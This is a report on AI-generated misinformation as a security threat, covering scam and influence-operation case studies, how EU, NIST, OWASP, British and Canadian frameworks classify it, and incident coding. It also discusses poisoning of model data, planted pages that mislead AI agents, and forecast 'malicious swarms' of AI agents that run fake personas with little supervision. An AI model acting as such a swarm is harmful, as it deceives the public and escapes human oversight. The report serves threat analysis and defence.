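# AI-Generated Misinformation as a Cyber Threat: Risk Assessment and Evidence of Effects

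## What AI-generated misinformation is and how it becomes a security problem

AI-generated misinformation is false or misleading text, audio, images or video that comes from an AI system. It ranges from a court case that a chatbot made up to a forged recording of a finance director. Security agencies and companies care about it because deception has always been one of the main ways into an organisation. A criminal who can trick an employee into revealing a password doesn't need to crack it. Generative AI, meaning systems that produce new content from a prompt, makes it easier to trick people in this way and to address a whole population under false names.

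### The terms

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation that people spread to deceive. Neupane, Fernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Impacts and Risk of Generative AI Technology on Cyber Defense*, define misinformation more narrowly, as deliberately created falsehood, even if the people passing it on believe it. Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, complain that writers often use these terms interchangeably, so one organisation's count of "misinformation incidents" may not be comparable with another's.

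Intent separates disinformation from a chatbot's unintended error. A language model may give the wrong founding date for a company although nobody wanted to mislead the reader. Neupane and colleagues define deception as requiring a deceiver who gets the target to accept a specific false version of reality, in order to make the target act to the deceiver's benefit. The model's mistake involves no such deceiver. The same wrong date can still become either misinformation, if a user repeats it in good faith, or disinformation, if a speculator circulates it knowing it is wrong.

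Synthetic media is text, audio, images or video made or substantially altered with AI, whether for honest or dishonest purposes. A deepfake is a synthetic image, video or audio recording of a real person saying or doing something they did not. The name comes from the deep neural networks that generate or manipulate the images, as *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024) explains.

EU law defines deepfakes more broadly. The AI Act's definition, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, also covers objects, places and events, provided the result would falsely appear authentic or truthful. In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission (2026) adds that the thing shown need only be plausible and that no intent to deceive is required. A realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating the staff therefore counts, as does a cloned voice, but an implausible scene such as a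 sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. Text falls under a separate labelling rule, which is limited to material that informs the public on matters of public interest. A fraudulent email written by a chatbot is therefore synthetic media but not a deepfake under either definition.

### The steps of a deception operation

In a hypothetical case, a criminal uses a recorded conference talk to clone the voice of a machinery maker's managing director, then phones a clerk in the company's accounts department on a Friday afternoon. The caller says that an acquisition is about to close, that the lawyers need €400,000 by five o'clock, and that the clerk must keep it quiet. The clerk believes the call is real and sends the money.

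Analysts break attacks like this into steps, a method they took from network defence, where the defence company Lockheed Martin developed the "cyber kill chain". The method is useful because a defender who stops one step can disrupt the attack. Schneier (2019), in *Toward an Information Operations Kill Chain*, proposed using it for information attacks on democracies. Nimmo and Hutchins drew up a single ten-phase chain that covers scams, hacking and influence operations. Influence operations are coordinated efforts to shape what an audience believes or does while hiding who is behind them.

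Some real operations skip phases of the chain, and Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) warn in *Interrupting the Chain* that the stages of a disinformation campaign overlap and run in parallel. The order below (target, facts, content, accounts, delivery, exploitation) is for convenience. Nimmo and Hutchins would put accounts near the front, because an operator usually needs an account to look through people's social media profiles.

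The best recent evidence of what AI contributes at each step comes from the companies that sell it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, describes users whom the company banned. One group, probably in China, asked ChatGPT for a ranked list of US states with many federal agencies and officials, and for the online forums where economics and finance professionals gather. The model answered from public sources, which saved the users some hours of research. Choosing a target still requires judging who has something worth taking. In the invented case, the criminal needed someone who could release a payment. A romance scam that probably ran from Cambodia used ordinary marketing methods, aiming its advertisements at Indonesian men through the keywords "golf", "yachts" and "fine dining".

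The next step is gathering facts, where AI mostly reduces the work of reading and rewriting. The operator still needs access to the facts. One of the accounts in China uploaded screenshots of a LinkedIn profile and had the model use details of that person's career in a flattering offer of paid consultancy. OpenAI could not tell whether the users ever sent the emails, and found no sign that anyone replied. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* had forecast in January 2023 that personalised content, until then an expensive tactic, would become cheaper.

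AI saves the most effort in making content, and much of that effort is language work. Scammers who posed as American lawyers used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages to and from their victims, sometimes asking for "American English" or a lawyer's style. They also had it produce a fake New York State Bar Association membership card. However, people willing to steal content already had plenty of it without AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a sham think tank, the International Burke Institute, whose promotional posts came from ChatGPT. But of 36 articles that the investigators sampled from its website, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

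Accounts and channels are the step that AI changes least. Platforms usually send a code to a phone number before they open an account, and a grey market sells the answers to those codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports average prices over the year to July 2025:

| Country | Average price of one fake-account verification |
|---|---|
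| Russia | $0.08 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| Japan | $4.93 |

The high prices in Japan and Australia reflect the cost of SIM cards and rules on photo identification, which better software can't remove. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's service worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. Much of the difference depended on whether the number came from a physical SIM card. Phone verification therefore does limit the creation of fake accounts, though only weakly in some places. Verifying a hundred accounts costs about $10 at the British price and $493 at the Japanese one.

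AI helps with minor parts of this step. Operators in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. But fraud requires more than a login. The caller in the invented case also needed a bank account that would accept €400,000 and allow it to be moved out before anyone asked questions.

AI-generated misinformation needs an audience to spread. In one Russian-linked case in its February report, OpenAI traced a batch of seven tweets to a single prompt and found six of them on six different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827. OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably mattered more than the AI origin of the text. Six tweets with different wording are weak evidence for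 a general rule, but a more than two thousandfold gap in views is hard to explain by the writing.

AI does change the conversation after first contact. The Indonesian advertisements led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and asked each man for his preferences. It then passed him to the scammers' Telegram accounts, where human operators worked alongside further automation.

OpenAI describes scams as "ping, zing, sting", meaning that scammers make contact, stir up emotion and extract money. In the Indonesian case, so-called mentors pushed victims through a series of increasingly expensive "tasks" to persuade them to make a last payment, which the scammers called the "kill". The scammers used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to write daily reports with an estimated kill value for each victim. Judging by the scammers'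 own messages, they targeted hundreds of people at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify these figures.

Influence campaigns that use AI still employ people. A user with links to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT polish status reports on a covert campaign against critics of the Chinese government. Those reports pointed to at least hundreds of human operators and thousands of fake accounts, as well as AI models running on the campaign's own machines. The same user had asked for help planning an operation against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, and the operation apparently went ahead without it. The case also shows the main weakness of OpenAI's evidence, which is that the company sees what people do with its own product but little of what they do with other AI products. Its cases are good evidence of which tasks operators give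 to AI, but not of how common such operations are.

### Three kinds of target

The clerk is a chosen target, and targeted deception aims at a specific act, such as transferring money or giving up a password. The act usually leaves a trace, so investigators can add up losses. Researchers can also send test messages to volunteers and count who falls for them. It is harder to establish afterwards whether AI was involved, because a victim rarely has a recording of the call.

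When the target is the public, there is no single act to count. Views and followers measure exposure, not belief. The videos attacking Takaichi had at most four views each when OpenAI checked, which is good evidence that they failed. Even four million views would not have shown that anyone in Japan thought worse of her. To show that, researchers need surveys or experiments that compare people who saw the material with people who did not.

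Much of this activity is also lawful. The DISARM Foundation, which maintains a catalogue of influence techniques, describes foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI, the EU's term) as a mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour that is manipulative, intentional and coordinated. Its catalogue therefore records how operators behave, not whether a given post is true.

AI-generated misinformation could also mislead security teams and AI systems that rely on outside information. Security teams use cyber threat intelligence, which consists of reports and data on attackers and software flaws, to decide what to protect. A forged report could lead them to fix the wrong thing. AI chatbots search the web for users and may repeat falsehoods planted there. A European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) briefing on AI and information manipulation has a separate heading for chatbots' vulnerability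 to manipulation. Experiments are easier to run on these systems than on the public, because a researcher can feed a system a falsehood, check its output, and repeat the test as often as necessary. These experiments can't measure how often real attackers attempt such attacks.

### Risk, and what security is supposed to protect

Security planners bring two ideas of their own to all this. One is that risk combines likelihood with damage. The European Commission's text of the AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm taken together with its severity, and the US standards agency NIST describes it as typically a function of the same two things. Neither definition lays down how to combine them. The simplest way is to multiply, and for a fraud the likelihood splits into two parts:

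expected yearly loss = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success

Suppose the machinery maker receives 20 fraudulent calls a year, one in a thousand works, and each success costs €400,000. The expected loss is 20 × 0.001 × €400,000, or €8,000 a year. If voice cloning lets criminals make ten times as many calls, the expected loss rises to €80,000, even though each call is no more convincing. Requiring staff to ring the director back on a known number reduces the chance that a call works, and capping single payments reduces the loss when one does. The firm can roughly estimate each term in this calculation, but there is no agreed unit for measuring the damage when the target is an electorate.

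Information security protects confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read information, integrity means that nobody has improperly altered it, and availability means that users can get it when they need it. ASPR's *Appendix B*, a glossary from the US health department's preparedness office, defines the security risk of information systems as risk that arises from losing one of these three.

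The invented fraud fits this badly, because no secret leaked and no server went down. One of NIST's definitions of a threat lists unauthorised access, the destruction, disclosure or modification of information, and denial of service. But the clerk had every authorisation needed, and the bank carried out the instruction correctly. The fraud worked because the clerk was mistaken about who was on the phone.

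The clerk's belief arguably comes under integrity, because the firm treats a director's instruction as information it can act on, and this instruction was forged. If the caller had instead asked for a change to a supplier's bank details, the firm's records would now be wrong, and few security officers would hesitate to call that a loss of integrity. The clerk's belief can also be checked, because the real director can say whether the call took place.

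A voter's belief about a minister, by contrast, has no owner and no master copy, and the voter is entitled to change it for good reasons or bad ones. Damage to reputation does not by itself show that misinformation is a security problem. NIST's 2010 risk guide, which InterPARES Trust quotes, counts harm to an organisation's image and reputation as a possible impact only where it follows from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. A deepfake that ruined the managing director's name without affecting the firm's systems or data would not meet that condition.

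Some researchers have responded by naming new fields. *A Survey of Social Cybersecurity* (Mulahuwaish, Qolomany and colleagues, 2025) uses "cybersecurity" only for computer systems, networks and digital data. It uses "social cybersecurity" for threats that work through human behaviour and social trust, and "cognitive security" for the psychological side. These terms bring beliefs into the study of security without stretching "integrity" to cover them, but they don't specify which organisation should be responsible for protection.

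Misinformation is easier to classify as a security problem when it reaches AI systems and security tools, because whatever they take in is data. A false entry in a threat database is a loss of integrity in the ordinary sense. When a chatbot repeats a false page from the open web, that is nearly a loss of integrity too, except that whoever published the page needed no one's permission.

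## Where security frameworks place AI-generated disinformation

Security agencies disagree about where AI-generated disinformation belongs in their reports. The EU treats information manipulation as a separate threat, with its own chapter alongside those on cybercrime and espionage. Canada's signals intelligence agency counts influence campaigns among the cyber threats to elections, while Britain's cybersecurity agency leaves such campaigns out of its assessment of AI. In a well-known list of risks for software built on language models, "misinformation" means a fault in that software.

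Much of the disagreement arises because the bodies protect different things. In the example of the hypothetical machinery maker, a cloned voice was used to trick a clerk into paying €400,000. Most agencies would classify that case separately from a faked video in which an energy minister seems to announce power cuts, even though the same software could have produced both voices.

### The European Union

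Both the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and its diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), work on disinformation. In 2015, EU governments first asked the EEAS to deal with Russian disinformation campaigns. An introductory page on the EEAS website, *Information Integrity and Countering Foreign Information Manipulation & Interference (FIMI)*, describes FIMI as a growing "security and foreign policy threat".

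*Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference (FIMI) and Cybersecurity* (Magonara and Malatras, 2022), produced with the EEAS, sets out a method for analysing manipulation campaigns and cyberattacks together. FIMI refers to manipulative behaviour rather than false content, so a genuine photograph can qualify if fifty fake accounts push it with a misleading caption. The method excludes falsehoods that people spread unintentionally, because these need different remedies. Exposing the people responsible makes sense against a coordinated campaign, but not against a citizen who believed something untrue.

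Fraud is harder to place, because a phishing email also contains false information meant to deceive. Magonara and Malatras include phishing only where it helps to manipulate the wider information environment, for instance by capturing accounts that are then used to spread disinformation. Under this rule, the minister's video counts if a foreign actor or its proxies arranged it, but the call to the clerk does not.

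Magonara and Malatras tried the method on 33 publicly reported events from January 2020 to mid-June 2022. The direct target was connected with the state in 18 of them, such as a ministry, a legislature or a political party, and citizens were the indirect target in 19. EU cybersecurity law concentrates on critical sectors such as energy and transport, and they concluded that for disinformation the media should count as critical too. The data were poor. Some events were single incidents and others were whole operations containing many incidents, and in 13 cases the analysts couldn't tell which asset the event had affected. They presented the exercise as a proof of concept, and the sample is too small and too mixed to show any trend.

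The 2023 edition of ENISA's annual Threat Landscape listed "information manipulation and interference" as one of eight prime threats, alongside others such as ransomware, malware and supply chain attacks. Earlier editions had used the heading "disinformation – misinformation", so the new name moved the emphasis from false content to manipulative behaviour, as the joint report had done. Social engineering, which covers phishing and other tricks on individuals, remained a separate threat on the list.

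*ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025) has a different layout, with separate chapters on cybercrime, state-aligned activities, FIMI and hacktivism (politically motivated hacking). The arrangement is slightly awkward because the FIMI chapter sorts attacks by what the attackers do, while the other three sort them by who carries them out. A Russian state operation to discredit a government could in principle go under either FIMI or state-aligned activities.

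The chapters also draw on different data. ENISA's analysts collected 4,875 incidents between July 2024 and June 2025, mostly from open sources. The FIMI chapter, which ENISA wrote jointly with the EEAS, uses 86 operations that the EEAS found through its own monitoring, all with suspected links to Russian activity. Boutemeur and colleagues warn that these cases are illustrative and do not support conclusions about general trends. Because different teams collected the two sets, the ratio between them, a little under 2%, would only compare the teams' monitoring efforts.

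The same volume discusses AI-made deception in several places. The FIMI chapter covers Matryoshka, a Russia-aligned operation that makes videos impersonating European institutions and first cloned an EU official's voice in June 2025. A separate chapter on general trends covers AI-written phishing emails and voice scams. Its passage on the blurring lines between states, criminals and hacktivists includes the annulled first round of Romania's 2024 presidential election, in which the country's intelligence agencies reported AI-driven misinformation.

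Boutemeur and colleagues also describe their phishing figure much more broadly in the executive summary than in the general chapter. In the chapter, they write that over 80% of phishing emails identified between September 2024 and February 2025 reportedly used AI "to some extent", citing a report by the security training company KnowBe4. In the summary, the figure is more than 80% of observed social engineering activity worldwide, a category that also includes phone calls, text messages and fake websites.

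Hacktivism poses the opposite problem, because some attacks on computers look much like propaganda. The pro-Russian group NoName057(16) floods public websites with traffic to knock them offline. It claimed more attacks on EU organisations than any other hacktivist group, but Boutemeur and colleagues found almost no confirmed outages. They suggest the attacks are partly an information operation. ENISA still classifies them as hacktivist denial-of-service attacks, a category that made up most of the incidents it recorded.

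*Threat Landscape 2026* (ENISA, 2026) keeps the separate chapter on FIMI, between those on state-nexus and hacktivist threats. "Fraud and impersonation" is now the first key threat under cybercrime, so the clerk's caller would fall in the cybercrime chapter and the minister's video in the FIMI chapter. AI has no chapter of its own, and ENISA describes it as a tool that criminals, state hackers and information manipulators have all adopted. ENISA published this edition on 22 September 2026, and it covers calendar year 2025. The previous edition ran to the end of June 2025, so the two overlap by six months, and adding their totals would count some incidents twice.

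### How analysts record an incident

Analysts need an agreed way of describing operations before they can count them. The fourth EEAS report on FIMI threats (EEAS, 2026) defines an incident as an action that one or more threat actors carry out with specific objectives and an intent to deceive. An incident consists of observables and TTPs. Observables are concrete traces, such as an account name, a web address or a video file. TTPs describe the actors' behaviour. Tactics are their operational goals, techniques are the actions that serve those goals, and procedures are particular combinations of techniques that may point to one actor.

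Related incidents with a common objective form a campaign. Above that level, the EEAS uses the term "information manipulation set" for tools, behaviours and resources that seem to come from the same source, such as Matryoshka. A set is a digital footprint whose owner may be unknown, so analysts can group incidents before anyone can say who ordered them.

Analysts use two catalogues to describe the techniques themselves. ATT&CK, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains, describes how hackers behave, from gathering resources to damaging a system. DISARM applies ATT&CK's structure to influence operations. Its "Red" part lists what manipulators do, and its "Blue" part lists countermeasures. Magonara and Malatras found that neither catalogue was enough alone. DISARM was good at describing a set of incidents with a common goal, and ATT&CK at describing a single intrusion. They recommend starting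 with a DISARM tactic, then identifying which ATT&CK techniques supported it.

The minister's video can serve as an example. Suppose that someone clones the minister's voice, breaks into a regional radio station's X account and posts the video there four days before an election. Sixty fake accounts on X and Bluesky then repost it automatically. An analyst might code the incident like this:

| What the analyst found | Catalogue and code | Technique |
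|---|---|---|
| The cloned voice | DISARM T0088.001 | Develop AI-generated audio |
| Automatic reposts | DISARM T0049.003 | Bots amplify by forwarding and reposting |
| The same video on two platforms | DISARM T0119 | Cross-posting |
| Sixty new fake accounts | ATT&CK T1585.001 | Establish social media accounts |
| The radio station's stolen account | ATT&CK T1586.001 | Compromise social media accounts |

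The 2022 method also has fields for victim, motive, duration and attribution. It separates primary from secondary victims because the organisation an attacker breaks into is often only a way to reach someone else. Here the primary victim is the radio station, and the secondary victims are its listeners and perhaps the government. The "threat actor" entry would be "not officially attributed" until somebody produced evidence.

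This method measures severity mostly by reach. The video is at level 1 while only the fake accounts share it, and at level 2 once other people notice it. A peaceful protest over the imaginary power cuts would raise it to level 3, and violence or property damage would raise it to level 4. The form does not record how many people believed the minister. Magonara and Malatras call the secondary effect of such events "often speculative".

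The analyst then puts the record into STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a data format that security teams use to exchange threat intelligence. STIX represents an incident as objects and the links between them. The radio station becomes an identity, the video's address an observable and each technique an attack pattern, while the unknown operator can be entered as an intrusion set. Links connect the intrusion set to the attack patterns it uses and the identity it targets. Another agency can load the file and search its own records for the same address or combination of techniques, which would be slower with a written report.

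By 2022 the DISARM techniques were available as STIX attack patterns, and the EEAS encoded all 540 incidents in its report on 2025 in this format. The records are therefore consistent with one another, but the EEAS acknowledges that it doesn't monitor every region or language, so they may not be representative.

In the example, only one line of the coding concerns AI. If the analyst does not recognise the voice as synthetic, that line becomes an ordinary entry for audio content and the rest of the record stays the same. Any count of AI incidents therefore depends on how well analysts can detect synthetic media and whether they use the available codes. In the 2025 Threat Landscape, Boutemeur and colleagues print DISARM codes beside most of the behaviours they describe, but none beside AI, which they report only as a percentage of cases (14.3%). No whole number of cases out of 86 produces that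 percentage, so they probably used a slightly different total.

In ATT&CK, by contrast, MITRE added an entry in 2024 for obtaining AI tools, which it groups with the other resources that attackers acquire before an attack. An analyst can therefore record that an attacker had a voice cloner without recording which calls or videos the attacker made with it.

Magonara and Malatras also matched the most common DISARM tactics with ATT&CK tactics and found that "Resource Development" ranked first every time. They concluded that cyberattacks matter most in the early stages of an operation, and that detecting certain hacking techniques might give early warning of a disinformation campaign.

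The tally is weaker evidence than it looks, because Resource Development includes creating or buying accounts and domains, which requires no break-in. The sixty fake accounts in the example would count towards it. Initial Access, getting a foothold in somebody else's network, is closer to what most people would call hacking. Among matches with the DISARM tactic of developing content, Resource Development came up 52 times and Initial Access 14 times. The source reports were often too vague to identify the specific technique, so the figures don't show how many of the 52 involved a theft.

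### NIST's two kinds of integrity

By contrast, NIST's generative AI profile, AI 600-1, separates "information integrity" from "information security" in its list of twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. NIST published the profile in July 2024 as a companion to its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework.

NIST places large-scale disinformation campaigns under information integrity, along with content that doesn't distinguish fact from opinion or fiction. Its information security category covers AI-assisted hacking, malware and phishing, as well as attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with a model's training data. The minister's video belongs under information integrity, while the call to the clerk fits better under information security because it is a spoken form of phishing.

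The word "integrity" has its usual technical meaning in information security, but in "information integrity" it refers to the quality of the information that circulates in a society: whether people can trust it, whether it makes uncertainty clear, and whether people can tell how carefully anyone has checked it. A database full of falsehoods can still have perfect integrity in the technical sense if it preserves them faithfully.

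NIST also separates two more things that other bodies tend to include in misinformation. It puts a model's own confident errors under "confabulation" and sexual deepfakes under a heading for obscene and abusive content. The profile, a guide for organisations that build or use AI, suggests actions for managing each risk, but NIST doesn't count incidents under any of the twelve headings.

The future of the information integrity category is doubtful. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation from the parent framework, as part of a wider US withdrawal from work on the subject. The profile is voluntary, so companies can keep using its categories whatever the government decides, but they can't assume that NIST will keep the information integrity category up to date.

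In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, which it now calls "SI" systems, for super intelligence. The draft is open for comment until 18 December and concentrates on agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. It sorts attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A web page planted to mislead an AI agent presumably belongs in this taxonomy, but if the same page misled a human reader, it would be an information integrity problem.

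### OWASP and the British and Canadian agencies

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications that use large language models. "Misinformation" is ninth in the 2025 edition. OWASP defines it as false or misleading output that looks credible, and gives hallucination, in which a model fills a gap with invented content, as the main cause. Ninth in the previous edition was "overreliance", the tendency of users to accept a model's output, which OWASP now says makes misinformation more harmful.

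This is a weakness in a product, and its consequences can be ordinary, such as a customer suing over a chatbot's bad advice. But attackers can exploit it too. Coding assistants sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker can register the invented name, fill the package with malware and wait for a programmer to follow the recommendation. OWASP gives this as an example of misinformation, while Boutemeur and colleagues call it "slopsquatting" and group it with attacks on the AI supply chain.

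OWASP's list has its own entry for deliberate poisoning of a model's data, so it too separates intentional from unintentional cases. The list does not cover the cases of the clerk and the minister, because neither deception reached its victim through an application the victim was using.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sets the narrowest scope. Its May 2025 assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, examines how AI will change cyber intrusion and expressly excludes wider threats such as influence operations. It covers deception only as a way into a system. The NCSC judges that attackers are almost certainly already using AI to improve their social engineering, study victims and look for software flaws. Using a cloned voice to trick an employee into revealing a password clearly falls within this scope. The minister's video does not, although its makers' theft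 of the radio station's account might.

That exclusion is weak evidence of how dangerous the NCSC thinks influence operations are, because an agency that advises organisations on securing their systems can reasonably limit itself to threats those organisations can defend against. But a reader who relied on this assessment alone would learn nothing about AI-generated disinformation aimed at the public.

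*Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Process* (2025), published by Canada's signals intelligence agency, Communications Security Establishment Canada, covers both AI-enabled cyber threat activity and AI-enabled influence campaigns. It defines the first in the traditional way, as the use of AI to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. In the second, cyber threat actors use AI to research targets and covertly manipulate online information. This second definition depends heavily on who is acting, so an influence campaign falls within the agency's remit partly because the people running it are already "cyber threat actors".

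The agency found 102 reported cases in which someone used generative AI to interfere with or influence an election in 2023 or 2024. They affected 41 of the 151 elections it examined, or 27%. It also reports 60 synthetic disinformation campaigns and 34 known or likely cases of AI-enabled botnets, which are networks of automated social media accounts. According to the agency, the 102 cases involved creating disinformation, spreading it and harassing politicians, all of which fall under influence in its definition. It had not seen anyone use generative AI for social engineering against an election, though it could not rule out that this had happened.

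Nearly everything the agency could count in its report on cyber threats was manipulation of people. One likely reason is that these cases are easier to see. A fake video has to be public to work, whereas a phishing email goes to one person and seldom shows who or what wrote it.

The rise in cases may partly reflect a change in the report's scope. Earlier editions covered cyber threats to elections in general, while this one, which Communications Security Establishment Canada published in March 2025, covers only AI. Analysts who search for AI cases will find more of them. Generative AI also certainly became cheaper and easier to use after 2021 to 2023, the period in which the previous edition counted a single case. Because the agency left out campaigns that didn't use AI, its figures can't show what share of all election disinformation uses AI.

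Canada's category is also wider than disinformation. The agency includes sexual deepfakes of politicians and other public figures, almost all of them women, because they discourage the people they depict from taking part in democratic life. It believes that most were unconnected to a deliberate influence campaign, but that someone probably planted such material at least once to sabotage a candidate. Many of these cases would fall outside the EU's definition, which requires coordinated manipulation.

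The units in the table below differ too much for Canada's 102 cases, the EEAS's 540 incidents and ENISA's 86 operations to be added or compared meaningfully.

| Framework | Category used | Asset protected | Unit counted | AI generation recorded separately? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint EU method, Magonara and Malatras | FIMI/disinformation, analysed alongside cyberattacks | Values, procedures and political processes | Event, either an incident or an operation | Only through DISARM codes |
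| ENISA Threat Landscape 2025, Boutemeur and colleagues | FIMI as its own chapter; AI phishing under general trends | EU and national public institutions | Operation | Yes, as a share of cases |
| EEAS report on 2025 | FIMI | Democratic processes and EU foreign policy | Incident | Yes, as a share of incidents |
| DISARM | Manipulation techniques | None specified | Technique | Yes, with its own codes |
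| ATT&CK | Hacking techniques that may support a campaign | Company networks, cloud services and mobile devices | Technique | Only as a tool the attacker obtained |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Information integrity, apart from information security | Information circulating in society | None | All entries concern generative AI |
| OWASP list, 2025 | Misinformation as a weakness of an application | Applications and their users | None | All entries concern language models |
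| NCSC assessment to 2027 | Influence operations out of scope | Computer systems | None | All judgements concern AI |
| Communications Security Establishment Canada | AI-enabled influence campaigns, among cyber threats | Elections, politicians and voters | Reported case | Counts only cases that used AI |

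## The case for treating it as a cyber threat

Scams, extortion and theft existed long before computers, and each now has an online version that is safer for the criminal and reaches more victims. Mazurczyk, Lee and Vlachos (2023), in *Disinformation 2.0 in the Age of AI*, argue that the same is happening to disinformation. People have lied to the public for centuries, but the internet lets a liar reach far more people much faster, and AI now produces forgeries that are hard to spot. They conclude that disinformation "should be rightfully considered a cyber threat".

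The analogy fits some cases better than others. Extortion was a crime before it moved online, and its victims could go to the police, whereas most political lying was legal in print and is still legal online. The call to the machinery maker's clerk is an old confidence trick carried out with a faked voice, but the faked video of the energy minister is less like anything the police used to handle.

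Caramancion, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Missing Case of Disinformation from the Cybersecurity Risk Continuum* that security bodies should officially recognise disinformation as a cyber threat. Of the 13 manuals, glossaries and similar sources they checked, only two mentioned it. Whether it belongs in the other eleven depends on how "threat" is defined. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security counted only activity meant to compromise a system or the information in it. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, counted anything that can act against an asset and cause harm, which includes disinformation but also physical hazards such as a burst pipe.

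The case for treating AI-generated misinformation as a cyber threat rests on four premises: that the same people and tools are involved in both hacking and manipulation, that AI removes the old limits of skill, language and labour, that the damage can match that of other cyberattacks, and that existing cyber defences also apply to misinformation.

### The same people, servers and methods

In March 2026, EU governments added the Iranian company Emennet Pasargad to their cyber sanctions list. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision amending Decision (CFSP) 2019/797 concerning restrictive measures against cyber-attacks* (2026), the company compromised a Swedish text-message service and offered the subscriber database of the magazine Charlie Hebdo for sale. It also hijacked advertising billboards during the Paris Olympics and used them to show disinformation. The French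 Foreign Ministry's *Cybersecurity* (2026), a statement issued the next day, accused the company of both cyberattacks and information manipulation.

The same supplier can also serve both manipulation campaigns and cyberattacks. In a decision published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), the EU sanctioned the chief executive and the owner of Stark Industries, a web host registered in Britain, and accused the firm of helping Russian state-linked groups hide both activities from European authorities. Influence operations sometimes begin with hacking. In an interview, *Meta new kill chain model tackles online threats*, Nimmo gave the example of Ghostwriter, a campaign against NATO's presence in Eastern Europe, whose operators took over accounts and then used them in the operation.

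But two threats that share a server can still be distinct. The decision that sanctioned Stark's managers also sanctioned a fishing company whose boats repeatedly loitered near critical infrastructure, so being sanctioned together doesn't make two activities the same kind of threat. A better test is whether stopping the hacking would have stopped the manipulation. It would have in Paris, where the messages appeared on hijacked billboards, but it would not stop sixty newly created accounts from reposting the minister's video. Sanctions also don't show how common the overlap is, because governments choose which cases to pursue and how much to publish.

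Experts disagree about how closely disinformation and cybersecurity are connected. For *Connecting Disinformation and Cybersecurity* (2026), García-Alcaraz, Aguado-Terrón and Ruipérez-Valiente interviewed eight experts in January 2025. All eight saw a link, but six described it as circumstantial, mainly because both activities happen online. The two who considered it structural worked in cyber defence and cybersecurity. Five thought that the people behind cyberattacks and disinformation were connected, but that this was hard to prove.

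The experts' views converged during the interviews. García-Alcaraz and colleagues take this as a sign that the experts' earlier doubts reflected professional bias, but the questions may have contributed to the convergence. The interviewers moved from national security to "disinformation wars", a term they had invented for the study, and seven of the eight experts accepted it.

This evidence supports investigating misinformation and cyberattacks together more strongly than it supports classifying them together. An analyst who traces a phishing campaign to a server has good reason to find out what else runs on it, whatever that other activity is called.

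### What AI removes, and what a swarm would add

Mazurczyk and colleagues write that, until recently, people made and spread disinformation largely by hand, reposting it from another account if a platform removed it. The three researchers expected AI to change this in four ways. It would write more convincing falsehoods, alter existing content slightly so that filters missed it, and plan how to spread material without setting off bot detectors. It would also attack the filters so that they promoted falsehoods and demoted real news. This last use is the most clearly a cyber threat because its target is a computer system.

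*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a January article in *Science* by 22 researchers, begins its argument with an influence operation run by people. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts aimed at Americans. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think the case shows how cost, posting pace and slow learning limit operations run by people.

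A malicious swarm is a set of AI agents that keep their identities and memories over time and pursue a shared goal while varying what they say. The agents adapt to reactions in real time, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

Earlier bot networks might have used sixty new accounts to repost the minister's video together, which is fairly easy to spot because unrelated people seldom post the same thing at the same moment. A swarm's accounts might instead have joined parents' groups and football forums months earlier and chatted about other things. When the video appeared, one would post worries about an elderly mother's oxygen machine, and another would ask which shops had generators. The software would track which remarks drew replies and produce more like them. Someone who read several of these forums would find what looked like independent confirmation of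 the power cuts.

Schroeder and colleagues worry most about this false consensus, because people take cues from what others seem to believe. A crowd can judge better than an expert, but only if its members judge independently.

Most of this is a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms as "conditional claims" and say that platform design and business incentives will affect whether they occur. Swarms that run millions of small experiments on their audiences, or develop their own social norms, are projections. The article also cites past events, such as deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, but deepfakes can be made without a swarm.

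In October a different team with the same lead author reported "no clear evidence" that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, separate four levels of capability:

| Level | What the AI does | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted content | Writes, translates and varies messages for human operators | Many documented cases |
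| Coordinated personas | Maintains distinct identities for many accounts, mostly under human direction | Some documented cases |
| Adaptive campaign | Changes messages and targets in response to reactions, with less supervision | Components demonstrated in simulations |
| Goal-revising swarm | Also changes the campaign's intermediate goals and reassigns tasks | Speculative |

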